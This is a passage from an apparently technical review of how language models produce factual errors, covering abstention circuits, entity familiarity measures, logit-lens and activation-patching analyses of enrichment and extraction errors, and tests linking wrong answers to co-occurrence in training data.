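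Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind the choice between answering and declining. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, each a mixture of answerable and unanswerable ones. They first collected the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know", which form the abstention set $\mathcal{A}$. All other tokens form the commitment set $\mathcal{C}$. The commit-abstain margin compares the highest logit $z$ in each set, just before the model writes anything:

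$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

If the model's best answer token has a logit of 12 and its best abstention token has a logit of 9, the margin between them is +3 and the model starts to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (average AUROC 0.81), but it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

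To find the responsible components, the researchers gave every attention head and MLP layer a gate that could scale its output down to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. A component counted as part of the circuit if its gate resisted the pressure. This selected a median of 5.2% of each model's components. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, which often failed to reverse the push to answer.

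The names of the two groups can mislead, because removing either one made models answer more. This was expected for the components that promoted abstention, whose removal changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. But removing the components that promoted answering changed 31.7% from abstaining to answering and 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the answer-promoting components help the margin distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, rather than simply raising it. Doubling or tripling either group's output mainly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

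Reading the components was more useful than changing them. A small classifier using their individual contributions made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than deciding by the sign of the margin. It also cut needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. So the models contained usable information about answerability that was only partly reflected in their final decisions.

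However, the study's unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document, and it didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. The question about Brenda Johnston's birthplace is answerable, because somebody could look it up even if the model never read about her. The study therefore doesn't explain why the model answered "Portland", but measuring its margin in a chat model takes little extra work. If the margin is only just above zero, a slightly stronger tendency to abstain would have prevented the error.

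Refusals are a poor measure of whether a model is familiar with a subject. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked the largest model in each of four families about real and invented Polish people and places. A simple classifier trained on the activations at the end of the question could tell real subjects from invented ones in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. But three of the models never refused in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time when asked about cities, so its refusals partly reflected caution about biographies.

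How often a model makes up an answer about an unfamiliar subject also varies with the relation being asked about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about 15 relations of invented subjects. A relation is linear if one fixed linear transformation approximately turns each subject's vector into the vector for the answer. The models made up answers instead of refusing more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A model can apply such a transformation even to a name it has never seen, which may explain the result, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

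### Rare, invented, recent and misspelled names

A subject can be unfamiliar for several reasons, and what the model is likely to have stored depends on the reason. Some subjects are rare, meaning that the training text mentioned them only a few times. The model may still have stored the fact, as Calderon and colleagues found for many obscure facts, so rarity alone doesn't establish why it answered wrongly. For rare subjects, it is especially important to reword the question and to ask several questions about the subject.

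The model can't have stored any facts about an invented subject, so invented names are useful for calibrating the attention-blocking test. But they may differ from real names in ways unrelated to knowledge. Brzezinka matched real and invented names closely in token count and checked that the invented people and places didn't exist, but a classifier that used only short sequences of letters from the names still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79. The classifier based on activations did better, but part of its success could come from invented names looking slightly odd. An invented name can also contain familiar parts, which the model can use to predict a nationality or a generation.

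People and works that became known after the model's training cutoff avoid the first problem, because their names are real. Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff. As predicted, the unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles and the known-entity latents less often. But a recent subject isn't always new to the model. A song can share its title with an older one, and a politician who became famous last year may already have had a long career.

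A misspelled name can also make a familiar person look unfamiliar. "Michael Joordan" activated Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity latent, while "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity one. The misspelling breaks the name into tokens that rarely appear together in the training data, so the model may not connect them with the basketball player.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how often a model's answer changes with the name used for the subject. They took 14,672 facts and asked about each subject under its Wikipedia title and under other names, abbreviations or misspellings that redirect to the same page. All 13 models they tested sometimes got a fact right under one name and wrong under another. Differences in accents or punctuation usually had little effect, but initials and pseudonyms caused more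 errors. In a preliminary test of Pythia 12B on a different dataset, 23.7% of name pairs gave one right and one wrong answer.

For example, Pythia correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but said he was an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The official title isn't always the best name to use. The model gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro, but the right one when the question called him Pepillo II.

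Trying other names is an easy test before concluding that a subject is unfamiliar to the model. If the model answers correctly about Pepillo II, it has probably stored the fact and failed to retrieve it from the other name. Like a successful rewording, that run can serve as a reference for patching. One correct answer could be a guess, though, so it is worth repeating the test with another fact about the same person.

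### What page views show about familiarity

Researchers often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar a subject is to a model, because most developers don't publish their training data. Page views count how many people looked up a subject, so they only indirectly measure familiarity, which depends on the model's training data. The two are related, but how closely depends on which subjects we compare.

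Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked this directly with OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They counted how often the names of 2,000 subjects appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of text and compared the counts with page views. The average rank correlation was 0.76 across all subjects, where 1 would mean that both measures rank them identically. It was only 0.10 among the rarest subjects and zero among rare people.

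The high overall figure is also partly due to the choice of subjects. For each type, such as people or places, the researchers took only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent from a larger sample. Page views easily separate a head of state from an obscure local official, but they barely help determine which of two obscure officials appeared more often in the model's training data, which is often what we need to know to explain an error.

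Other comparisons vary for similar reasons. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between a popularity score and frequency in the Pile, a public training dataset. Its 525 concepts ranged from India, with 3.8 million mentions, to a video game with 49. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and how often names occurred in a sample of Wikipedia articles. Counts of how often a subject appears in Wikidata, a public database of facts, aren't a good substitute for either. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), these counts had a rank correlation of 0.26 with frequency in Dolma, another public training dataset.

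A model's familiarity with a subject also depends on the language of its training text. Brzezinka compared page views on Polish Wikipedia with familiarity scores that classifiers computed from the models' activations. Among real subjects, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 for models with extensive Polish training, but at most 0.11 for Gemma-4 and Qwen3. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version trained further on Polish text. So a singer who is very popular in Poland may be largely unfamiliar to a model trained on little Polish text.

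Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, when OLMo's training data ended, because later attention can't have influenced the model. Someone who checks today's page views for a person recently in the news may wrongly conclude that an older model should recognize the name.

If the training data is public, it is better to count mentions of the subject there directly, including aliases and common misspellings but excluding other people with the same name. Even an exact count measures familiarity with the person rather than with the fact, since a thousand articles could mention a footballer's goals without giving his birthplace.

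## Testing whether attention heads failed to select the right answer

A model can recognize Obama, have Honolulu stored as his birthplace, and still answer "Chicago" because its attention heads didn't bring Honolulu to the last token. To test for this, an experimenter checks whether the right answer is readable in the enriched subject vector, then replaces the outputs of the upper attention layers at the last token and checks whether the model now answers correctly. Neither result is enough alone, because a readable answer may play no part in the model's prediction, and a patch can restore the right answer by supplying it from outside.

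### Reading the right answer with the logit lens

The usual tool for the reading step is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and sends an intermediate vector straight to the model's output stage. For a vector $z$ it computes

$$p(z) = \text{softmax}\big(E\,\text{LayerNorm}(z)\big)$$

$E$ holds one vector per vocabulary token, and LayerNorm rescales $z$ as the model does before its final prediction. The result ranks every token. If Honolulu ranks 40th out of 50,000 at the token "Obama", the vector probably carries some information about Honolulu. Geva and colleagues used this method to find Marvel and Avenger in the vector for Iron Man.

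The same idea, applied to a single component's output, is called direct logit attribution. The residual stream is a sum and the output stage is nearly linear, so an experimenter can calculate how much each head adds directly to Honolulu's logit. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, also split each head's contribution by the token it reads from, which separates what a head adds by reading "Obama" from what it adds by reading "born". The calculation leaves out any effect the head has through later components.

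The lens is least reliable in early layers. The model's output stage was trained to work on the last layer's vectors, and an early layer may represent Honolulu in a form that only later layers convert into a prediction. A low rank for Honolulu can therefore mean that the information is absent or that the lens can't decode it. A tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, reduces this problem, but like any trained decoder, it may pick up information that the model doesn't use.

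A model may still store the right answer even if it is missing from the subject vector. Even when recall succeeds, the answer can rank low in that vector, as it did in Geva and colleagues' experiments. Part of the fact may also be stored in the attention heads. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose own weights linked a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread across 150 heads.

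### Enrichment and extraction errors

Yu and colleagues were the first to sort factual errors by whether the right answer was readable in this way. They took about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a dataset that words each relation in several ways, and kept only relations with one right answer per subject. They tested Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They treated the most probable capitalized token as the model's answer and discarded prompts where none of the model's top 50 tokens was capitalized.

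For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token in every layer and recorded the right answer's best rank across layers. If that rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other models), they called the error an extraction hallucination. They interpreted these errors as cases where the MLP layers had supplied the right answer but the attention heads had failed to select it. They called all other errors enrichment hallucinations.

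| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Enrichment | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The 1% rule has some support, because the vast majority of correct answers passed it. But it is easier to pass than it sounds, because an answer has to pass in only one layer. If ranks were random and independent across GPT-J's 28 layers, the right answer would reach the top 1% in at least one layer in $1 - 0.99^{28}$, or about 25%, of cases. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers this figure, but names of countries and cities may rank well above the average token whenever the subject is a proper name, which would raise it. GPT-J's 32.7% is close enough to these odds that we can't ignore chance.

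Some prompts also contain the answer. The sample queries include "Honda RA272 is produced by" (Honda) and a question about the capital of Porto District (Porto). The lens could find these answers in the subject vector because they are part of the name. In other prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", the question comes before the name. Languages in general, including the right one (Dutch), can then rank highly in the vector at "Horta" even if the model has stored nothing about the Belgian architect. A useful control is to replace Horta with other people and see how high Dutch ranks for them.

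Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge, but this is hard to reconcile with Pythia's results. The two models are about the same size and were both trained on the Pile. GPT-J was slightly more accurate, yet enrichment errors made up more than twice as large a share of its mistakes as of Pythia's. The lens may decode GPT-J's MLP outputs less accurately, so a difference in these shares between two models is weak evidence that their errors have different causes.

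Individual labels need checking too. The paper illustrates extraction hallucinations with a prompt about where Vladimir Nabokov was born, which Llama-2 completed with "Russia". The dataset lists Germany as the answer, but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. In one of the enrichment examples, the model completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine". It may have been giving a date, in which case the problem would be the prompt's wording rather than enrichment.

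### What the patching experiment measured

The lens shows what is readable, so Yu and colleagues used patching to test which activations affected the answer. Their score is the answer score with its sign reversed, where $o'$ is the wrong answer and $o$ the right one:

$$y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the wrong answer. The experiment has three runs:

1. Run the failed prompt, save its activations and record the score $y$.
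2. Add noise to the subject's embeddings, keep the noise draws that pass a filter, and record the new score $y'$.
3. Run the noised prompt again, overwrite one activation with its value from the first run, and record the score $y''$.

For enrichment errors, the largest effects came from lower-layer MLP outputs at the subject's last token. For extraction errors, they came from upper-layer attention outputs at the prompt's last token. All three models showed this pattern, which is the one to expect from the two labels. How to interpret it depends on several details that the published version describes inconsistently.

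The most important problem is the direction of the patch. The researchers describe the third run as putting an activation from the hallucinating run into the noised run. But they interpret the result as if they had done the reverse, writing that an activation from a truthful run should make the model more factual. These experiments can give different answers, as restoring and corrupting can in causal tracing. Patching from the hallucinating run tests which activations are enough to bring the wrong answer back, while patching from a truthful run tests which are enough to correct it.

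The formula for the indirect effect doesn't show whether the patched activations restored the wrong answer or helped correct it. *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as $y'' - y$, although its description of the third run compares it with the second, which would be $y'' - y'$. An activation that restored the wrong answer would push $y''$ back up towards $y$, making $y'' - y$ negative or close to zero. Inserting a helpful activation into the failed run would also make it negative. Yet the scales of the published heat maps run upwards from zero. The first version of the paper subtracted the noised score instead, which gives positive values if the patch brings the wrong answer back. Yu, Cao and colleagues probably ran the experiment as described and measured which activations supported the error.

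If so, the result for enrichment errors is a little surprising. Restoring the lower MLP layer's original output made the wrong answer more probable again, which suggests that the layer was supplying something in favour of that answer. A layer that had supplied nothing useful might be expected to have little influence on the answer.

The second detail is the noise filter. The main text describes the kept draws as those that make the right answer more probable than the wrong one, which requires $y' < 0$, but it gives the condition as $y' < 1$. At a score just under 1, the wrong answer is still about 2.7 times as probable as the right one. The appendix describes an even looser filter that keeps any noise that lowers the score. About 71% of draws did this, and they lowered the score from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, which still leaves the wrong answer about ten times as probable. That average would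 be impossible if every kept draw scored below 1, and the first version also required only that the score fall. The experiment therefore probably used the looser filter, and the wrong answer was still more probable in many of the supposedly truthful runs.

The strict filter would have removed 86% of noise draws on enrichment errors, compared with 45% on extraction errors, because those draws failed to make the model prefer the right answer. The enrichment results would have come only from the roughly one draw in seven that reversed the preference, and those draws may not be typical. The loose filter gives a more representative sample, but one with few truthful runs to copy from.

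The effects are also modest. The noise lowered the score by 9.4 on average, while the heat-map scales for single layers go no higher than about 1.5. Patching is therefore better at distinguishing the two groups of errors than at explaining any single error.

### External features and the first version

Yu and colleagues checked whether the two groups also differed in features that didn't depend on the lens. The published version averages these features over three models, and the first version reports them for Llama-2 alone.

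| Feature | Enrichment (published) | Extraction (published) | Early-site (first version) | Late-site (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Noise draws that left the wrong answer ahead | 86% | 45% | 78% | 51% |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.17 |

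They take the third row as a sign that in extraction errors the model is close to the right answer, so a small disturbance can make it switch. But "Chicago" may have been ahead because the name Obama made it more likely. In that case, hiding the name with noise would remove that advantage and leave two plausible cities, each of which might rank first about half the time. An answer like "April" comes mostly from the rest of the sentence, so noise on the name wouldn't change it. The row may therefore measure how much the wrong answer depended on the subject, whether or not the model had retrieved the right answer.

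The entropy row contradicts the published text. According to the text, models were less certain when they made enrichment errors. Entropy is higher when a model is less certain and spreads its probability over more tokens, but it was lower for these errors (4.54 against 4.76). In the first version, the numbers and the text agree. The finding may have held for Llama-2 but not for the three-model average, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, high uncertainty is not a reliable sign of an enrichment error.

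The two versions also define their categories differently. In the first version, the researchers compared the average indirect effect of the upper half of the layers at the prompt's last token with that of the lower half at the subject's first token. They called an error early-site if the lower half had the larger effect and late-site otherwise. By this rule, 31.9% of Llama-2's errors were early-site and 68.1% were late-site. They then checked this with the lens and found that the lower MLP layers wrote about as much of the right answer in late-site errors as in correct answers. In the published version, they sorted the errors with the lens and used patching as the check.

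The two methods agree on average whichever one sorts the errors, which is encouraging. However, neither version reports how often they put the same error in the same group, which matters for diagnosing a single wrong answer. An early-site error is not by definition an enrichment error. The first version attributed late-site errors to both upper-layer MLPs and attention, while the published one names only attention.

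In an experiment that appears only in the first version, the researchers estimated the indirect effects in GPT-2 XL with gradients, as attribution patching does, and trained a classifier on the estimates to predict whether an answer was wrong. It was 70.7% accurate on ParaRel, 69.8% on questions typed into Google and 60.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on the best simpler features came within 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, so the estimated effects added little for detecting wrong answers beyond ordinary activations and gradients.

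### Repairing both steps

If the diagnosis is right, strengthening the faulty steps should reduce errors. In the published version, Yu and colleagues trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, adding this term to the usual training loss:

$$L = -\sum_{l}\log p_m^{(l)}(o) \;-\; \sum_{l}\log\frac{p_a^{(l)}(o)}{p_a^{(l)}(o')}$$

Here $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens gives for the MLP and attention outputs of layer $l$. The first sum is larger when MLP layers write the right answer, and the second is larger when attention layers favour it over the wrong one.

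Llama-2's accuracy on paraphrases of the Google questions reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on the same data. It still correctly answered 95.5% of the questions it had previously gotten right, compared with 82.3% after ordinary training. Pythia improved from 37.9% to 46.9% and GPT-J from 34.4% to 43.8%. On TruthfulQA, the gains over ordinary training were 4 to 11 points, although a competing method did slightly better on Pythia.

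The repair works, but it provides less evidence about the cause of the errors than it could. The training data contains the right answers, so it can teach a model facts it never knew. The researchers also always trained both steps together, in layers 20 to 25, even though their patching had located the enrichment fault in lower MLP layers. A more informative experiment would train with only the attention term and compare the effect on the two kinds of error. If attention heads cause the extraction errors, this training should fix many more of those than enrichment errors.

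### Other evidence that models fail to select a stored answer

Small models offer a cleaner case, because the experimenter knows exactly which facts they were trained on. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained models on 4,096 subjects with 16 attributes each. Below the models' storage limit, 84–89% of errors fell into families that the theory predicted. In nearly all of these, the model returned another attribute of the right subject, like giving a person's employer when asked for their birthplace. When these models erred, the right attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096. But the pattern depended on how the models learned. With frozen subject embeddings, only 10% of errors were of this kind, compared with 84% in ordinary training at the same accuracy.

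A simple behavioural test for large models is to supply the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Ruscio and Thompson did this with 16 models. On English questions with answers longer than one token, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while random, wrong and generic prefixes didn't help. They conclude that many errors happen because the model outputs the wrong first token, even though it could have completed the right answer.

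The cue can also reveal the answer. Given "Hon", a model asked for a city might write "Honolulu" almost regardless of whom the question is about. To control for this, the experimenter can give the same cue after questions about other people. The test is more informative when the first token fits several answers, as "San" does.

### What extraction heads do

Chughtai and colleagues found that several groups of components in Pythia 2.8B contribute to a factual answer, rather than one head choosing it from a list. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", each group raised the scores of a set of tokens, and the answer was the token with the highest total.

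Subject heads read mainly from the subject, here the Colosseum, and extract its attributes, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads read mainly from the question and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. A third group does both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of countries in general. Italy scores highest because it is both an attribute of the Colosseum and a country. The researchers classified a head as a subject head if its contribution from reading the subject was on average more than ten times its contribution from reading the question, and as a relation head if the reverse was true.

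Subject heads often extract an attribute that the prompt doesn't ask for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". This usually doesn't cause a wrong answer, because the relation heads favour countries. But the model can output the unwanted attribute if the signal from the question is weak or if that attribute is also of the right type.

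In an invented example about Obama's birthplace, heads that read his name add 4 to the logit for Chicago and 3 to the logit for Honolulu, the correct answer. Components that read "born in the city of" add 2 to each, so Chicago wins by 6 to 5. Removing any head that gives Chicago more than one point of net support would make Honolulu win, even though no head has malfunctioned. For an error like this, it is more accurate to say that the heads together favoured Chicago than to say that one of them failed.

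The additive account may be incomplete. Geva and colleagues describe the last token as querying the subject for the requested attribute, which would mean that the question controls what the heads extract. *InversionView* (2024), a study that reconstructs what information an activation contains, argues that simple addition could also explain their results, since they measured whole attention layers rather than single heads. The 25 heads it examined mostly moved the subject's main attribute, though different heads sometimes moved different ones. If this is typical, selection errors should be most common when the question is about a less prominent attribute.

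### Context retrieval heads and the limits of ablation

Ablation has produced much stronger results for heads that copy from the prompt. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random five-character passphrase in long passages from books and asked models to repeat it. Switching off 87 context retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and switching off 58 in Qwen2.5 7B cut it to 0.58. Switching off the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

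In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026), Kadir, Hossain and colleagues looked for attention heads that connect domain names with IP addresses. Each prompt contained a record with both, so the researchers point out that the task is to copy rather than recall. In five models, they found between one and nine heads that passed all their checks.

In these studies, the list of important heads also depended heavily on the search method. In Bayram's tests, two ways of detecting context retrieval heads shared only 22% of their heads in Qwen and 47% in OLMo-2. Kadir and colleagues' two search methods had only 3 to 5 heads in common out of 20, even though removing either set did similar damage.

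Suppose an experimenter has instead found heads that retrieve stored facts, and removing them leaves a model unable to give people's birthplaces. This shows that correct answers need these heads, but not that the heads caused the Chicago error, because a component can be necessary for correct answers and still behave the same way when the model is wrong. During the error, the heads may have worked normally but received a poor subject vector (or attended less to an unfamiliar name). Or they may have supported Honolulu as usual while other heads gave Chicago more support.

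Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, ran both experiments on the same model and got very different results. They gave Pythia 160M prompts in which a variable's value changed several times and asked for the current one. The model sometimes gave an old value. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of these errors, compared with 9% for random sets of heads. But removing the heads that favoured the current value turned only 4% of correct answers into old values, hardly more than the 3% for random heads. Removing heads only when the model answered correctly would therefore have missed the heads that contributed to the errors. The model was very small and the task was copying from the prompt, but the same reasoning applies to stored facts.

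### Intervening in the failed run

To test whether the heads failed, the experimenter has to change their outputs in the run that gave the wrong answer. The usual patch replaces the upper-layer attention outputs at the last token with those from a rewording that the model answered correctly. If the model then answers Honolulu, the right attention output was enough to correct the answer. But the patch may simply have copied in the answer itself, which is likely if an output from the Bruno Mars run works just as well.

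A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it takes from those positions, and Guo and colleagues measured the two separately. In one important head, the attention weight on the current value was 0.75 when the model answered correctly and 0.40 when it gave an old value. The information the head passed on from that position hardly changed, so the difference in that head was in where it attended.

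The same separation is possible for a factual error. The experimenter copies only the heads' attention weights on "Obama" from the successful run, rescales the other weights so that the total is still one, and leaves the failed run's subject vector in place. If the model now answers "Honolulu", the failed run contained enough information to produce that answer, and the heads had read too little of it. This is much stronger evidence of failed selection than getting the right answer by restoring the heads' complete outputs, because the patch carries information about Honolulu only through the weights.

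The test is even simpler if both wordings begin with the same name, as in "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and "Barack Obama's birthplace is the city of". Provided the tokenizer splits the name the same way in both, the vectors at "Obama" are identical at every layer, because the differing words come later. If the model reliably answers one correctly and the other wrongly, enrichment at the name can't explain the difference.

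The error must then come from how the model processed the rest of the question or used the subject vector. The cause could still be the late MLP layers rather than the attention heads, as Ruscio and Thompson's results suggest. The experimenter should therefore patch attention and MLP outputs separately at the last token, and attribute the error to the heads only if changing their attention restores the right answer and an equally large change to other heads in the same layers does not.

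## Testing whether the wrong answer comes from co-occurrence in the training data

Suppose an experimenter has traced the answer "Chicago" to a few attention heads that read from "Obama". We know what the answer depended on and how it reached the output, but not why training linked Obama to Chicago. The two names may appear together thousands of times in the training text. A few pages may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. Or the model may have generalized from other Illinois politicians who were born in Chicago.

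Patching can't distinguish these histories, because its results depend only on the model's weights and the prompts. The association measure that Yu and colleagues used has the same limit, since they calculated it from the model's own vectors. Showing that co-occurrence caused the wrong answer therefore also requires evidence about the training data. A high co-occurrence count isn't enough by itself, because thousands of documents may mention both Obama and Chicago without having caused this answer.

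### Subject, wording and subsequence

A wrong answer can be associated with the subject, with the wording of the question, or with a scattered set of words from anywhere in the prompt. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) call such a set a subsequence in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*. In their example, Olmo 7B has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. The model may complete "He is El" with the name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but wasn't born in New York. Mentioning the film makes this answer more likely, even though the sentence says the singer never watched it.

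Each association predicts which changes to the prompt should move the answer and which should not.

| Association | Should change the answer | Should leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer (Obama, Chicago) | Swap Obama for someone with no link to Chicago | Ask for a different city, such as the one where his parents met |
| Wording and answer ("born in the city of", Chicago) | Reword the question | Swap in other people |
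| Subsequence and answer ("Lion King" and "El", Elton John) | Delete one of its words or phrases | Replace the text around it |

The last column is usually more informative, because swapping Obama for Bruno Mars should remove "Chicago" under almost any explanation of the error. If the model also answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama's parents met, the answer depends on the name and hardly on the question. An experimenter can run similar tests inside the model by blocking attention to the name or to the words that express the relation, and recording the logits of both cities.

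These tests show what the answer depends on, but they leave other explanations open. We would also expect the answer to depend only on the wording if the subject were unfamiliar to the model. An answer that depends only on the subject could come from a weak signal for the task, as in the Bluesmobile example. Subject associations are most plausible for well-known people, who were the subjects of most of the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found.

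### Early evidence from BERT and GPT-J

The ideal way to test whether the training data caused a wrong answer is to retrain the model on data with different co-occurrence counts and see whether its answers change. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) considered this impractical for large models. Their paper, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimates the effect from existing data instead. They tested 32 models of the BERT family, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. The models were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the researchers could count how often a subject and a possible answer appeared in the same sentence.

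For each subject, they compared the counts of the two terms that co-occur with it most often, adjusting for the size of the counts. They also wrote "anti-patterns", which change the relation but still call for the same type of answer, such as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y". A model that relies on the subject alone should give the same answer to the original prompt and its anti-pattern.

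BERT-base was 18.5 percentage points more likely to predict the answer that appeared most often with the subject in the training data than the second most frequent one. The equivalent effect for the question's wording was 12.4 points, and having seen the exact sentence in training added 3.0. But in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the same text, the wording had the larger effect, at 16.6 points compared with 5.8 for the subject. Which association matters more can therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

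The effect also varied greatly between relations. Across 25 versions of BERT, the subject effect averaged 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for places of birth. The paper's opening example is Obama's birthplace, with Chicago as the place that co-occurs most often with his name, but birthplace is one of the relations for which the evidence was weakest.

These estimates assume that Elazar and colleagues accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, which they acknowledge they can't test. The anti-patterns add uncertainty too, because a model that completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" may be relying on co-occurrence, or may have stored the true fact and handled "not" badly.

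Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J and other models that predict the next word, and counted how often subjects and answers appeared in the same document of the Pile. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. For example, GPT-J gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace instead of the correct answer, Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19.

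The figure was 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, and 0% for facts whose right answer appeared in every document about the subject. Much of this contrast follows from arithmetic, because no wrong answer can appear in more than all of the documents, and almost any well-known city will appear in more of them than a right answer that appears in almost none. To show that the model tends to give answers that often co-occur with the subject, we would need to know how often a randomly picked wrong answer of the same type would also co-occur with the subject more than the right one does.

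Kang and Choi also found that co-occurrence often predicts the right answer. When they limited the choices to answers that occur with the relation, picking the one that co-occurs most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time, about as often as GPT-J was. A model that relied on this shortcut would get many facts right, so it could look as if it had stored them.

### Tracing a subsequence

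Deleting phrases by hand only works if we already suspect the right ones. Sun and colleagues automated the search. They measure the association between an output $o$ and a subsequence $s$ as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ in the output} \mid s \text{ in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ in the output})}$$

If a model names Chicago in 3% of its answers overall, but in 30% when the prompt contains both "Obama" and "city", the association is log 10, or about 2.3. The search for the strongest association goes as follows:

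1. Make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar embeddings.
2. Run the model on the variants and record which outputs contain the wrong answer.
3. Score every token of the original prompt on its own and keep the best 20.
4. Extend each of these by one more token, score the results, keep the best 20 again, and repeat.

The researchers placed each subsequence, half as long as the original prompt, in new text, some of it random and some written by other models, and measured how often the same wrong answer came back. With Llama 70B, the error came back 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best of the standard methods for ranking tokens by importance. With Olmo 7B, the rates were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method because that method searches directly for words that reproduce the error, while the others rank tokens within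 a single prompt. On biographies, the closest of their tasks to the Obama question, the rates were lower, at 29% for Llama and 17.3% for Olmo.

In one example, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a paper from its web address but instead described a famous paper about the Adam optimizer. It gave the same answer even when fragments of the address appeared in a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

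If the associations are independent, their scores add up, and the model gives the wrong answer when that answer's total is higher. Sun and colleagues use this to relate several causes of error. If the wrong answer's associations are much stronger than the right one's, the model makes a confident co-occurrence error. If neither answer has a strong association, as with a rare subject, the choice is close to random. The independence assumption is doubtful, though. "Barack" and "Obama" nearly always appear together, so adding their scores would count much of the same evidence twice.

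Olmo's training data, Dolma, is public, so the researchers could also check the associations against it. For each subsequence, they measured the share of Dolma documents containing it that also contained the wrong answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the subsequence reproduced the error in Olmo. The correlation is the most direct evidence here that such associations come from the data, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Some of it may also reflect differences between tasks, because it was calculated across several of them. A document could be 4,096 tokens long, so the words could come from unrelated sentences.

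### Counting in an open corpus

For a single error, the experimenter can search a public corpus directly with Infini-gram, an index that counts words and phrases in corpora such as Dolma. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used Infini-gram to count how often medical diagnoses appeared with other concepts, describes some of its limits. Infini-gram finds co-occurrences only within 1,000 tokens, and it estimates the count if either term appears more than 500,000 times. Capital letters and leading spaces also change the tokens and therefore the counts, so a search for Obama has to combine several variants of the name.

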